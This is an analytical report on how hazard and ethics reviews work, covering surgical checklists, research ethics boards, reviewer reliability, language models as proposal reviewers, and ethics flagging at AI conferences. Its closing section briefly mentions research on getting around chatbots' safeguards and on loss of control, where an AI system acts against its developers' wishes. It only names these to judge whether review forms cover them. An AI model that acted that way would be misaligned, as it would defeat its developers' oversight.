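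The best-measured example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Haynes and colleagues compared patients before and after its introduction in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same kind of comparison after the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

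| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or procedures before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |

In the eight hospitals, complications fell by more than a third and deaths by nearly half. Neither fell significantly in Ontario. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing a checklist, but three had significantly more.

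The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. If the small difference in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 lives saved in three months. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a worthwhile benefit, but not with one as large as in the eight hospitals.

One explanation is that Ontario's staff did not really use the checklist. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The figures also date from 2013, well after the operations in the study, so they are weak evidence of what staff did at the time. Trained data collectors at the eight hospitals found that performance was far from perfect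 even after the checklist arrived.

Another explanation is that the eight hospitals got much more than a checklist. Each had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each hospital where its care was deficient, sent a training video and visited in person. The programme also required formal team briefings before and after operations, neither of which any of the eight had previously held. Urbach and colleagues note that only studies with team training or a broader safety system had found benefits on this scale. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also used an educational programme or some other special effort to introduce the checklist, so either their efforts were weaker or training does not fully explain the difference.

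Enthusiasm might also have made the difference. Urbach and colleagues tested this indirectly by comparing hospitals that adopted the checklist early with those that waited, assuming that early adopters were more enthusiastic. They found no sign that the early adopters did better.

Finally, the first study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, so any other improvement in those hospitals during the year would have looked like an effect of the checklist. Wealth does not explain the difference between its results and those from Ontario, because complications in the four high-income hospitals also fell, from 10.3% to 7.1%. The Ontario study had no control group either, but it covered over 200,000 procedures, so chance was much less likely to distort its results.

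Both studies probably tested forms under more favorable conditions than hazard review will ever offer. Many items on the surgical checklist are actions that doctors already know prevent harm, such as giving an antibiotic within an hour of the first cut. A nurse can see whether someone has done it, and an infection will show up within weeks. A hazard reviewer has to answer questions like "Could someone misuse this?" Even a careful answer can be wrong, and years may pass before anyone finds out.

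### The charge of box-ticking

Critics say that forms encourage people to tick boxes instead of thinking. Ontario's reported compliance fits this complaint, since a hospital that must publish its compliance rate has a reason to report one close to 100%. Authors who fill in a checklist about their own paper, as the AI conference NeurIPS requires, have a similar incentive to give the answers that cause the least trouble.

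Boards have also adopted forms mainly to prove that they did their job. After an accreditation body criticised its records, the board at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences introduced checklists for members to complete during meetings. The university's *New checklists to document IRB discussions and reviews* explains the reason with a saying from medicine: "If it's not written down, it didn't happen." With such forms, members may wrongly come to treat anything written down as done.

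The best argument for forms is that they make omissions visible. Lidz and colleagues had to record and transcribe 20 meetings to discover that boards were skipping the comparison of risks and benefits. If the boards had needed to write a sentence on each criterion, an administrator could have found many of the gaps in an afternoon. Trace and Kolstoe could spot contradictions in the English minutes only because the template had headings. A form can also show the person filling it in where the gaps are. One grant reviewer quoted in *Peer Review of Grant Applications* said that checklists made reviewers aware that their approach was "sometimes a bit fuzzy".

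This reply is convincing only if the form requires an answer that someone can check, and someone checks it. A tick beside "misuse considered" looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour on the question or a second. If the reviewer has to name the most harmful use they considered and the part of the paper that would enable it, a second reader can tell whether the answer makes sense. That takes longer, and a reviewer with thirty such questions will soon start giving superficial answers.

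Even a well-completed form can omit something important. Committees may approve an application even when information is visibly missing. Varga's review found that Swedish committees often approved experiments on genetically modified animals although the applications lacked ethically relevant information. Reviewers are also likely to miss an issue if the form has no question about it, which may be why the boards reviewing the HIV prevention study neglected its effects on communities. Cena-Diez's method covers accidents and explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, so a laboratory could complete all eight steps correctly without considering who might misuse the results.

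## Single boards, larger panels, independent scoring and AI reviewers

Institutions can also keep the same form and change who reviews a project and how they decide. They can let one committee decide for every site, add reviewers, have reviewers score a project before discussing it, or use a language model as a reviewer. Most of the measurements come from reviews of scientific merit, not danger, so they apply only roughly to hazard review.

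### One board for every site

Having a single ethics board review a study at every site prevents boards from contradicting each other. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required this for the American sites of most federally funded studies that run at several US institutions. A study is exempt if a law requires more than one board, or if the federal agency supporting it documents that a single board would be unsuitable.

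Biosafety committees have had no such rule. A multi-hospital cancer trial using gene transfer could therefore need three or more biosafety reviews, even when a single ethics board had covered every site. Caruso, Myatt and Bierer (2020), in *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, describe how 16 institutions in Boston and Cambridge, most with long-standing ties to Harvard, tried to fix this. Their leadership team met every two weeks for two years to write an agreement that lets one biosafety committee review a project for the others.

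Using the agreement is voluntary. A researcher or administrator proposes a reviewing committee, and each of the other committees decides, project by project, whether to accept its judgment. The reviewing committee handles the application, the approval and any suspension. Each institution still trains its own staff and inspects its own laboratories, since these tasks depend on local knowledge.

The arrangement probably improves some decisions as well as speeding them up. If a researcher wants to use a neighbouring institution's level 3 laboratory, the neighbour's committee is likely to understand that work better than the researcher's own committee does.

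The evaluation is thin, though. Caruso and colleagues report that duplicate reviews decreased and that no compliance problems had come up, but they give no counts, and fewer studies used the agreement than they expected. They fairly criticize duplicate review because no published evidence shows that it makes anyone safer, but they offer no evidence that dropping it is harmless. To find out, someone would have to compare the single committee's decisions with what the other committees would have decided.

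Committees may not accept a single decision anyway. Noronha, Cherian and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, surveyed 106 researchers and 136 ethics committee members with experience of such trials. Only 21% of the researchers and 31% of the members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site, but no alternative won a majority in either group. About 70% of each group foresaw that if one site's committee took the lead, its decisions could seem unilateral to the others. (Only about 12% of the people invited directly responded, so these may be the views of people who care unusually strongly about the subject.)

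Using a single board also doesn't make a verdict more likely to be correct. Nine of the twelve English committees eventually accepted the trial on milk feeds for premature babies, and three refused it. If each committee had controlled one hospital, the trial would have run at nine of the twelve. If one committee chosen at random had decided for all twelve hospitals, the trial would have had a 75% chance of running at all of them and a 25% chance of running at none. The expected number of hospitals is nine either way. Whichever side was right about opt-out consent, a single board would have reduced the chance of a mistake being made anywhere, but any mistake would have affected all twelve hospitals.

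That trade is much better when the danger is misuse. If ten independent committees each wrongly approve 10% of dangerous experiments, at least one will approve a given dangerous experiment about 65% of the time, whereas a single committee deciding for all ten will do so only 10% of the time. The drawback is that a single committee's wrongful refusal is final. If each of ten separate committees has a 10% chance of refusing a useful project, at least one will almost certainly approve it, but a single committee with the same error rate has a 10% chance of blocking it everywhere.

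Single review also hides inconsistent judgment. The problem is obvious when 20 local boards demand changes to a protocol that three others have approved, but if only one board reviews it, nobody learns how easily the decision could have been different.

### Adding reviewers

A panel's average score should be steadier than one person's, because individual quirks partly cancel out. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) estimated how many reviewers a reliable average requires for NIH's main type of research grant. In the study, 412 scientists reviewed real proposals with the applicants' names replaced by false ones. Each scientist scored three of the 48 proposals, so each proposal got about 26 reviews. NIH had funded half of the proposals as submitted and rejected the other half, funding those only after revision.

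They measured reliability, the share of the variation in panels' average scores that comes from consistent differences between the proposals. A reliability of 0 means the averages are pure noise, and 1 means another panel of the same size would give the same results. They estimated that the overall impact score, which matters most for funding, has a reliability of only 0.2 with three reviewers, about the usual number at NIH.

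The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as a panel does. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has:

reliability of k reviewers = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Setting k to 3 and the result to 0.2 gives r = 0.2 / 2.6, or about 0.077, for a single reviewer. Twelve such reviewers would reach:

12 × 0.077 / (1 + 11 × 0.077) = 0.92 / 1.85 = 0.50

Forscher and colleagues used a more general method and also arrived at twelve. The gains come slowly after that:

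| Reviewers | Reliability of their average score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.67 |
| 48 | 0.80 |

No laboratory will ask 48 people to read every proposal, but the table's figures are probably too pessimistic for hazard review. NIH eventually funded all 48 proposals, and proposals are hard to rank consistently when they are all fairly good. A laboratory's proposals presumably range from harmless to alarming, which should make the extremes easier to tell apart. The scientists also worked alone, whereas real NIH panels discuss their differences before giving final scores.

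Reviewers can also agree for bad reasons. They agreed most about the quality of the investigator, where three reviewers reached a reliability of about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that this is because anyone can count a scientist's papers and grants, and they note that such shortcuts can be reliable without being valid. Hazard reviewers who all trusted a famous laboratory would also agree with one another, even if their ratings were wrong.

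A more basic problem is that averaging hazard scores can dilute the most valuable opinion on the panel as if it were an error. Suppose four reviewers rate a project's risk as 1 out of 5, and a fifth, who has seen criminals use a similar method, rates it as 5. The average is 1.8, and the project looks safe.

Extra reviewers are more useful for finding objections. In the dual-use rating study, if a randomly chosen committee grew from five people to twelve, the chance that no member wants to stop the project would fall from 24% to 3% for the insects that spread viruses, and from 51% to 20% for the psychedelic drug. These figures are based on only eight experts per project, and the larger committee helps only if someone takes a lone objection seriously.

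### Scoring before the discussion

Discussion can bring a board to agreement without adding reviewers. Stark, for example, saw divided ethics boards end their meetings with unanimous votes. But review is consistent only if a different board would have reached the same decision.

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested this by recreating NIH review panels with experienced reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), they compared the ratings and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to a pool of 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers on the quality of the applications, or on how many strengths and weaknesses corresponded to a given score. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), an earlier article from the same project, found that after discussion in four panels, reviewers on the same panel agreed more, but different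 panels agreed less.

Suppose two panels of three each start with scores of 2, 4 and 6 on NIH's scale, where 1 is best and 9 is worst. Both average 4. Everyone on the first panel settles on 2 or 3 because its most persuasive member gave a 2, while everyone on the second settles on 5 or 6 because its most persuasive member gave a 6. The members of both panels now feel more certain, but the applicant's result depends on which panel got the application.

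*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) found something similar among AI safety researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 safety research proposals written by a language model. For each proposal, four researchers gave scores alone, then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the other pair's preferences. Guessing would match about 50% of the time.

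| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, discussion did not bring the researchers' opinions any closer to those of colleagues outside the conversation. Baig and colleagues emphasise the 68%, and they have some evidence that discussion contributed to it, since averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57%. But only 65 of the comparisons after discussion, fewer than a fifth, involved strong confidence, so the rise from 59% could be luck. If the rise is real, discussion seems to have done more to help the researchers learn which of their opinions to trust than to improve those opinions in general.

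The recordings of these conversations help explain the limits of discussion. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In about a third, someone had misread the proposal, both researchers found it confusing, or one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can clear up these problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. Two people can talk through either kind of difference and still disagree, or agree only because one gave way.

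So it is useful to collect scores before the meeting, even if the panel then changes them. The first scores preserve objections that members might drop during discussion, and they show whether the panel was divided.

Practice on shared cases might help with the disagreements over weights, because reviewers would discover that they were using the same scale differently. The English Shared Ethical Debate exercises give committees this kind of practice. But a single exercise can't show whether committees agree more afterwards. Testing that would require a second case that is new to everyone and a comparison with committees that hadn't practised. Somebody also has to decide which weights are right, because otherwise reviewers will only learn the trainer's weights.

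### AI reviewers

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether language models can review applications well, though they are a tempting answer to the shortage of reviewers because they cost very little and can read every application without tiring. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026), which covers applications to ethics boards, biosafety committees and animal committees, describes one study that gave ten ethics-board scenarios to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard. The chatbots spotted conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants, but their risk assessments were incomplete or inconsistent. The researchers did not assess the quality of the answers, and these chatbots are now badly out of date.

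Some people have built customised versions of ChatGPT for reviewing ethics applications. Hosseini and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no published report had assessed whether such tools were valid or reliable. They argue that people must always make the final decision, because it involves value judgments. But they see a use for AI in finding similar applications that a committee has already decided, which would suit boards that rely on members' memories of precedents.

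*TASTE* is the closest to a proper test, although it concerns the quality of safety research and not its hazards. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and felt strongly confident about after discussion. They asked 19 models which proposal the researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores matched the preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, narrowly better than guessing, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Newer models were not clearly better. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the oldest tested, scored 56%, while OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models each scored 48%.

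The 77% doesn't show that people are good at this in general, because the team looked for cases where humans agree. Anthropic, where two of the three authors work, explains that the team had no other way to define a correct answer. On the unfiltered proposals, the same researchers had agreed with each other barely more than half the time.

Readers who discussed *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong raised two further objections. The first was that only the researchers got to discuss the proposals. The second was that neither side put in much effort, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models had no web search. Effort does seem to matter for at least one model, Fable 5, which scored 48% when it spent little time reasoning and 60% at its maximum.

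Models can do some parts of research well. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models plan a series of experiments on a fixed problem, with a separate AI agent writing the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result. But running experiments shows whether an idea works, and a model judging a proposal doesn't get that feedback. Hazard review also involves judging proposals, usually with even less feedback.

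*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. Success on this set would not make a model a good hazard reviewer either, because a sound method makes a dangerous experiment more likely to work and therefore more dangerous.

### Why five runs are not five reviewers

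If a laboratory runs one model five times as a cheap substitute for a panel, the runs will probably agree, but their agreement is almost no evidence that they are right. When Baig and colleagues repeated a question to Claude Opus 5, the probability it gave to each proposal moved by only about 5 percentage points on average, yet its accuracy was 51%, about the same as chance.

Suppose five people each misjudge 30% of proposals, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote will be wrong only 16% of the time, because at least three of them must misjudge the same proposal. Now suppose one model also misjudges 30% of proposals but gives the same verdict on every run. Five runs will always agree, with a perfect kappa of 1, but their verdict will still be wrong 30% of the time.

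The Spearman–Brown formula can't be used to detect a mistake that all the runs share, because it counts whatever they have in common as signal. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives three runs a reliability of 0.98. That figure correctly predicts how well the three runs would match three more runs of the same model.

Using models from different companies should help, but less than one might expect. Some of the pairs in *TASTE* were two proposals answering the same question. The instructions told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but many did so anyway. When the models could see the question, 16 of the 19 chose the wrong proposal more than half the time, and these 16 came from eight developers. There were only 18 such pairs, so each model's score is rough. Still, independent guessing would not put so many models below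 50%, and a majority vote among them would probably have repeated the error.

Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 percentage points. This mistake is worrying for hazard review, because a model that gives too much weight to how well a paper answers its stated question may also rate too highly a paper that presents capabilities research as a solution to a safety problem. Baig and colleagues could find the mistake only because they had human judgments to compare with the models' answers.

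## How AI conferences flag and review risky papers

At the large AI conferences, people still review papers for hazards, in two steps. Ordinary reviewers, whose main job is to judge the science, flag a paper if they see an ethical problem. Specialist ethics reviewers then read the flagged papers and give advice. A dangerous paper that nobody flags usually won't reach a specialist.

NeurIPS has published more about its ethics review process than most conferences have about theirs. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes that year's process. Reviewers flagged a paper by ticking a box and could name the kind of expertise it needed. An algorithm then assigned the paper to two of the conference's 105 ethics reviewers, who joined the discussion and could question the authors. The conference chairs decided the most serious cases.

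Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made specific changes, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. Many other authors only had to add a discussion of the risks.

The specialists' expertise did not match the concerns reviewers flagged very well. Ninety-two specialists could assess discrimination and bias, which reviewers flagged in 34 papers. Only 34 could assess privacy and security, which reviewers flagged in 51 papers.

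### From impact statements to a checklist

NeurIPS first tried to make authors think about harm in 2020, when it required every paper to discuss its potential broader impact, good and bad. In the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), the conference also warned that it might reject a paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality.

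In 2020, NeurIPS gave thirteen papers an ethics review, rejecting four on ethical grounds and conditionally accepting seven, according to the chairs' account excerpted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). The number reviewed was small partly because a paper's chance of acceptance affected whether it got an ethics review that year, which was not the case in 2021. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, which conflicts with both the 2020 call for papers and the chairs' account. They may have meant a narrower promise, that no paper would be rejected solely because of its impact statement.

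That promise gave authors little reason to take the statement seriously. In a survey reported in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), more than 75% of the researchers who had submitted a paper believed that reviewers had not considered the statements. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

In 2021 NeurIPS made its broader impact statement optional and introduced a compulsory checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and justify each answer in a sentence or two. According to the copy of the checklist in *FormCoach* (2025), the conference rejects any paper that omits the checklist but generally does not reject one for answering "no", so a paper can be accepted even if its authors say they did not consider its societal impact.

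Many authors stopped discussing impact once they had the choice. Liu and colleagues searched the papers accepted in 2021 and found a discussion of societal impact in only 32.9% of them. They then read 231 of these discussions closely and found that 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm and 2.2% described something the authors had already done about it. Some authors blamed hypothetical bad actors or said that theoretical work has no societal impact.

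*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist as long and tedious, and argues that it teaches researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. The article also complains that the answers never reach a paper's readers. This is only partly fair, since NeurIPS publishes the checklist with the final paper, but after the references, where few people are likely to look.

Stricter enforcement is possible, but it has drawbacks. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, report that this led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, mainly because papers lacked the section. Several of the 20 security researchers they interviewed warned that too much regulation would encourage people to merely comply, for example by having a language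 model write the section.

### The same papers before two committees

In 2021 NeurIPS also ran the best test at any AI conference of how consistently reviewers flag hazards. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired the conference, chose 10% of submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees, neither of which knew that anyone else was reviewing the paper. After early rejections and withdrawals, 882 papers remained.

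The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of these papers, or 23%. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement, because 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews were counted as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27%.

The ethics flags hardly overlapped at all:

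| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The two committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%, which sounds excellent. But they flagged so few papers that they would have agreed on 95.0% by chance. Correcting for that gives:

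kappa = (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) = 0.0055 / 0.0497 = 0.11

Both this kappa and the one for acceptance, about 0.34, are calculated from the published counts. The committees had much higher raw agreement on ethics (95.6%) than on acceptance (77%), but a much lower kappa.

The two committees flagged the same papers more often than chance would predict. If each had flagged papers at random, they would have had fewer than one in common on average. When one committee flagged a paper, there was about a 13% chance that the other did too, compared with under 3% for papers in general. Still, a paper that one committee sent to an ethics reviewer would most likely not have been sent by a different committee.

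With only three shared flags, the kappa is a rough estimate. Still, if the committees had shared six, it would have been only 0.25.

Reviewers on the same committee rarely agreed either. Bengio and colleagues report that 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer, although nearly every submission had at least three reviewers. Some of the others may have seen the flag and felt no need to add their own, so this figure probably overstates the disagreement. The duplicate reviews avoid that problem because neither committee could see what the other had done.

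### How often the ethics reviewers agreed

The specialists seem to have been more consistent. In 2021, 202 papers received two ethics reviews. At least one ethics reviewer found no ethical issue in 61% of these papers, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer did find one. This divides the papers as follows:

| Ethics reviewers' judgments | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Both found an issue | 39% |
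| One found an issue and the other did not | 26% |
| Neither found an issue | 35% |

The reviewers agreed on about 74% of the papers. Because they found issues about half the time, they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa is (0.744 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.49. This is also a calculation from published percentages. A kappa of 0.49 is far from perfect agreement, but much higher than the 0.11 for flags.

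The two kappas come from different sets of papers, so the gap between them may be misleading. The committees had to pick out a few worrying papers from a random sample of mostly harmless ones. The ethics reviewers saw only papers that someone had already flagged, and usually knew what kind of problem to look for. Some of their agreement was also easy to reach, because some papers had been flagged for reasons such as poorly presented results, which two specialists will naturally agree is not an ethical issue.

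Even so, flagging looks like the weaker step. The natural remedy is to improve the way papers reach the specialists before adding more specialists.

The ethics reviewers were less consistent about whether authors had acknowledged a problem. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer said the authors had not, and in 43% of those cases the other reviewer said they had. The reviewers therefore disagreed on about 35% of the papers.

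These answers don't quite fit with the earlier ones. Neither reviewer found an issue in 35% of the papers, yet in 82% at least one said that the authors had not acknowledged "the issue". So in at least 17% of the papers, a reviewer said both that there was no issue and that the authors had not acknowledged it. The reviewers probably interpreted the form in different ways, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the form's wording.

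### False alarms and missed papers

Reviewers can make mistakes by flagging harmless papers or by missing risky ones. Organisers can count the first kind of mistake by reading the flagged papers. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers gave no category of concern for 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track. The ethics chairs read all 115 and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them, or about 90%.

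Reviewers in the separate datasets and benchmarks track also raised many false alarms, as 50 of the 81 papers they flagged had no apparent issue. The problems in the other 31 were mostly serious, and in four cases the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance.

Papers that reviewers should have flagged but didn't are much harder to count because nobody has a list of them. In both 2021 and 2022, the chairs searched all submissions for words associated with past problems, such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", and found papers that reviewers had missed. In 2021 they also found papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Bengio and colleagues recommended running such searches systematically in future.

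Keyword searches find only the problems someone thought to list. They would be better at finding a dataset with a known name than a new way to misuse a model, which authors might describe in ordinary technical language.

From 2023, main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern with every flag. The ethics chairs' report from NeurIPS (2023) counts 502 flagged papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions. It also gives totals for 2022, but these do not match the earlier ones:

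| Year | Source | Main track | Datasets and benchmarks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Luccioni and colleagues | 419 | 81 | 500 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, 2023 report | 362 | 112 | 474 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, 2023 report | 395 | 107 | 502 |

Neither post explains the difference. The 112 equals the 81 flagged papers plus the 31 with confirmed issues, so someone may have counted those 31 twice, though it could be a coincidence. In the first set of figures, the number of flags barely changed between the two years. In both sets, the rate fell, from 4.4% or 4.6% to 3.8%.

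The chairs interpreted the falling rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The new rule may be a better explanation, at least for the main track, because reviewers with only a vague worry could no longer flag a paper just by ticking a box.

The rule also makes it harder to compare the types of concern across years. Flags for discrimination and bias rose from 13% of flagged papers in 2022 to 31% in 2023, but some of that increase must come from reviewers who would previously have named no area. The chairs report that the share nearly tripled, but they divided the 2023 count by the 2022 total of 362 flagged papers instead of the 2023 total of 395.

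NeurIPS has published less about its ethics flags since 2023. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) does not give the number of flags, although it reports that the main track had grown to 21,575 submissions and acknowledges that growth makes reviewing noisier. At the main track's 2023 flag rate, about 690 of those submissions would have been flagged, requiring about 1,380 ethics reviews if each paper received two.

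ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so figures are available for it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) counted 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. Growth in submissions must account for part of this increase.

ICLR sends only some flagged papers to specialists. In 2023 its program chairs went through 190 flagged papers themselves, and the ethics committee discussed at least 20 in detail, according to ICLR (2023). Five of the papers received conditional acceptances. Two years later, many flags still had "no details", according to CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), a secondhand account of a meeting at the conference. It also lists misuse and attack methods without mitigation among the concerns reviewers raised.

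### Written reasons at the ACL conferences

At the 2021 North American conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, the organisers asked reviewers to give a brief reason for each flag. Reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 papers in the main track (NAACL, 2021), or 8%, nearly three times the NeurIPS rate that year. Two smaller tracks brought the total to 156 flagged papers.

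The ethics chairs checked the flags before assigning specialists. When a flag had no written reason, they told the reviewer to supply one or withdraw the flag. This cut the number of flagged papers to 113. Of the 30 that still had a good chance of acceptance, the chairs later recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions, and rejecting 4 on ethical grounds.

ACL's annual conference had a similar experience that year. According to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021), the ethics committee received about 247 papers, 50 of them in error. It attached conditions to 28 and rejected none. The committee would have rejected several other papers, but technical reviewers had already turned them down. Counts of ethical rejections therefore understate how many unacceptable papers the conferences receive.

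Most ACL conferences now use ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system that requires reviewers to justify every ethics flag in writing. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrive with the justification blank or filled with something like "N/A" or "None". Other reviewers flag papers merely because they lack an optional ethics section or cover a sensitive subject.

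A compulsory text box is not enough to get reasons for a flag. The North American chairs got better results because they read the flags and sent back any that gave no reasons.

Screening by chairs can also save specialists a lot of work. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) says that reviewers flagged 391 papers for the 2024 conference, but only 75 needed a full ethics review. The report lists verdicts for 56 papers: 1 had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major issues and 4 deserved rejection. In 2021, NeurIPS sent papers to specialists without such a screen, and neither ethics reviewer found an issue in about a third of them.

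The ACL result is less impressive than it looks. One chair and one reviewer judged each paper together, and the chairs had already decided that these papers looked problematic, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds. The report also includes no check on the roughly 300 papers that did not get a full review, so its figures would not reveal whether the chairs wrongly dismissed some of them.

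### What authors do after a flag

Nishi and colleagues studied whether ethics flags change the research itself. They searched for ICLR papers that were flagged, were not accepted and later appeared elsewhere. They read the candidates by hand and identified 446 pairs of original and resubmitted papers.

Of the 446 papers about which a reviewer had raised a concern, 217 made no changes related to it. Another 153 mostly changed how they discussed the concern, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 papers, or 17%, changed the methods or procedures that the reviewer had questioned, for example by removing personal identifiers or adding a safety evaluation.

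This is weaker evidence of irresponsibility than it first appears. Many flags are false alarms, which give authors no reason to redesign their experiments. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and papers that ICLR accepted after the authors fixed the problem. On the other hand, authors who did change their methods may have done so for reasons unrelated to the flag.

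Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview compared peer review to a "coin flip". Because the NeurIPS committees' flags overlapped so little, a paper resubmitted unchanged has a good chance of not being flagged for the same problem again.

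A conference has more leverage over a paper it is about to accept than over one it rejects. Eight papers were accepted at NeurIPS in 2021 only after the chairs had set conditions, and the NAACL chairs offered to read revised versions before the final deadline. Once a conference rejects a paper, it loses this leverage, and the authors can submit the same work to another conference.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the concerns still apply. This would stop authors from escaping a valid concern by changing conferences, but they would also have to disclose false alarms. A fair version would probably require them to disclose only the concerns that a specialist had confirmed.

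### Whether anyone reviews for misuse or loss of control

NeurIPS still uses the two-step process in 2026. Under the main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), ethics reviewers cannot reject papers, but program chairs may do so in extreme cases. According to the call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers give feedback and recommend ways to reduce harm, and rejections are rare and follow only gross violations of the conference's code of ethics.

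Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, researchers should consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, and should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. Anyone who exposes a security weakness should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

Reviewers can choose from eight types of major concern, including "Safety and security", privacy, discrimination, environmental impact and human rights. None is specifically about misuse or loss of control (an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop). A reviewer worried about either would probably choose "Safety and security", so the conference's counts would not separate these concerns from other safety problems.

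The form at ICML, the third of the big machine learning conferences, is less suited to such hazards. ICML (2026) lists "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", whose example is human rights, and "Privacy and Security", whose example is personally identifiable information. Reviewers can also choose "Other", and ICML asks them to explain any flag in detail.

So neither conference has a dedicated review for misuse or loss of control. Reviewers can raise both, but the form gives them little help in thinking of them. If the team that trains a model to catch its own mistakes on long tasks submitted this as safety research, a NeurIPS reviewer would find no question about what the training newly enables the model to do, and might see nothing to flag. The review would probably work better for the program that finds ways around chatbots' safeguards, because the code of ethics directly addresses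 the disclosure of security weaknesses.

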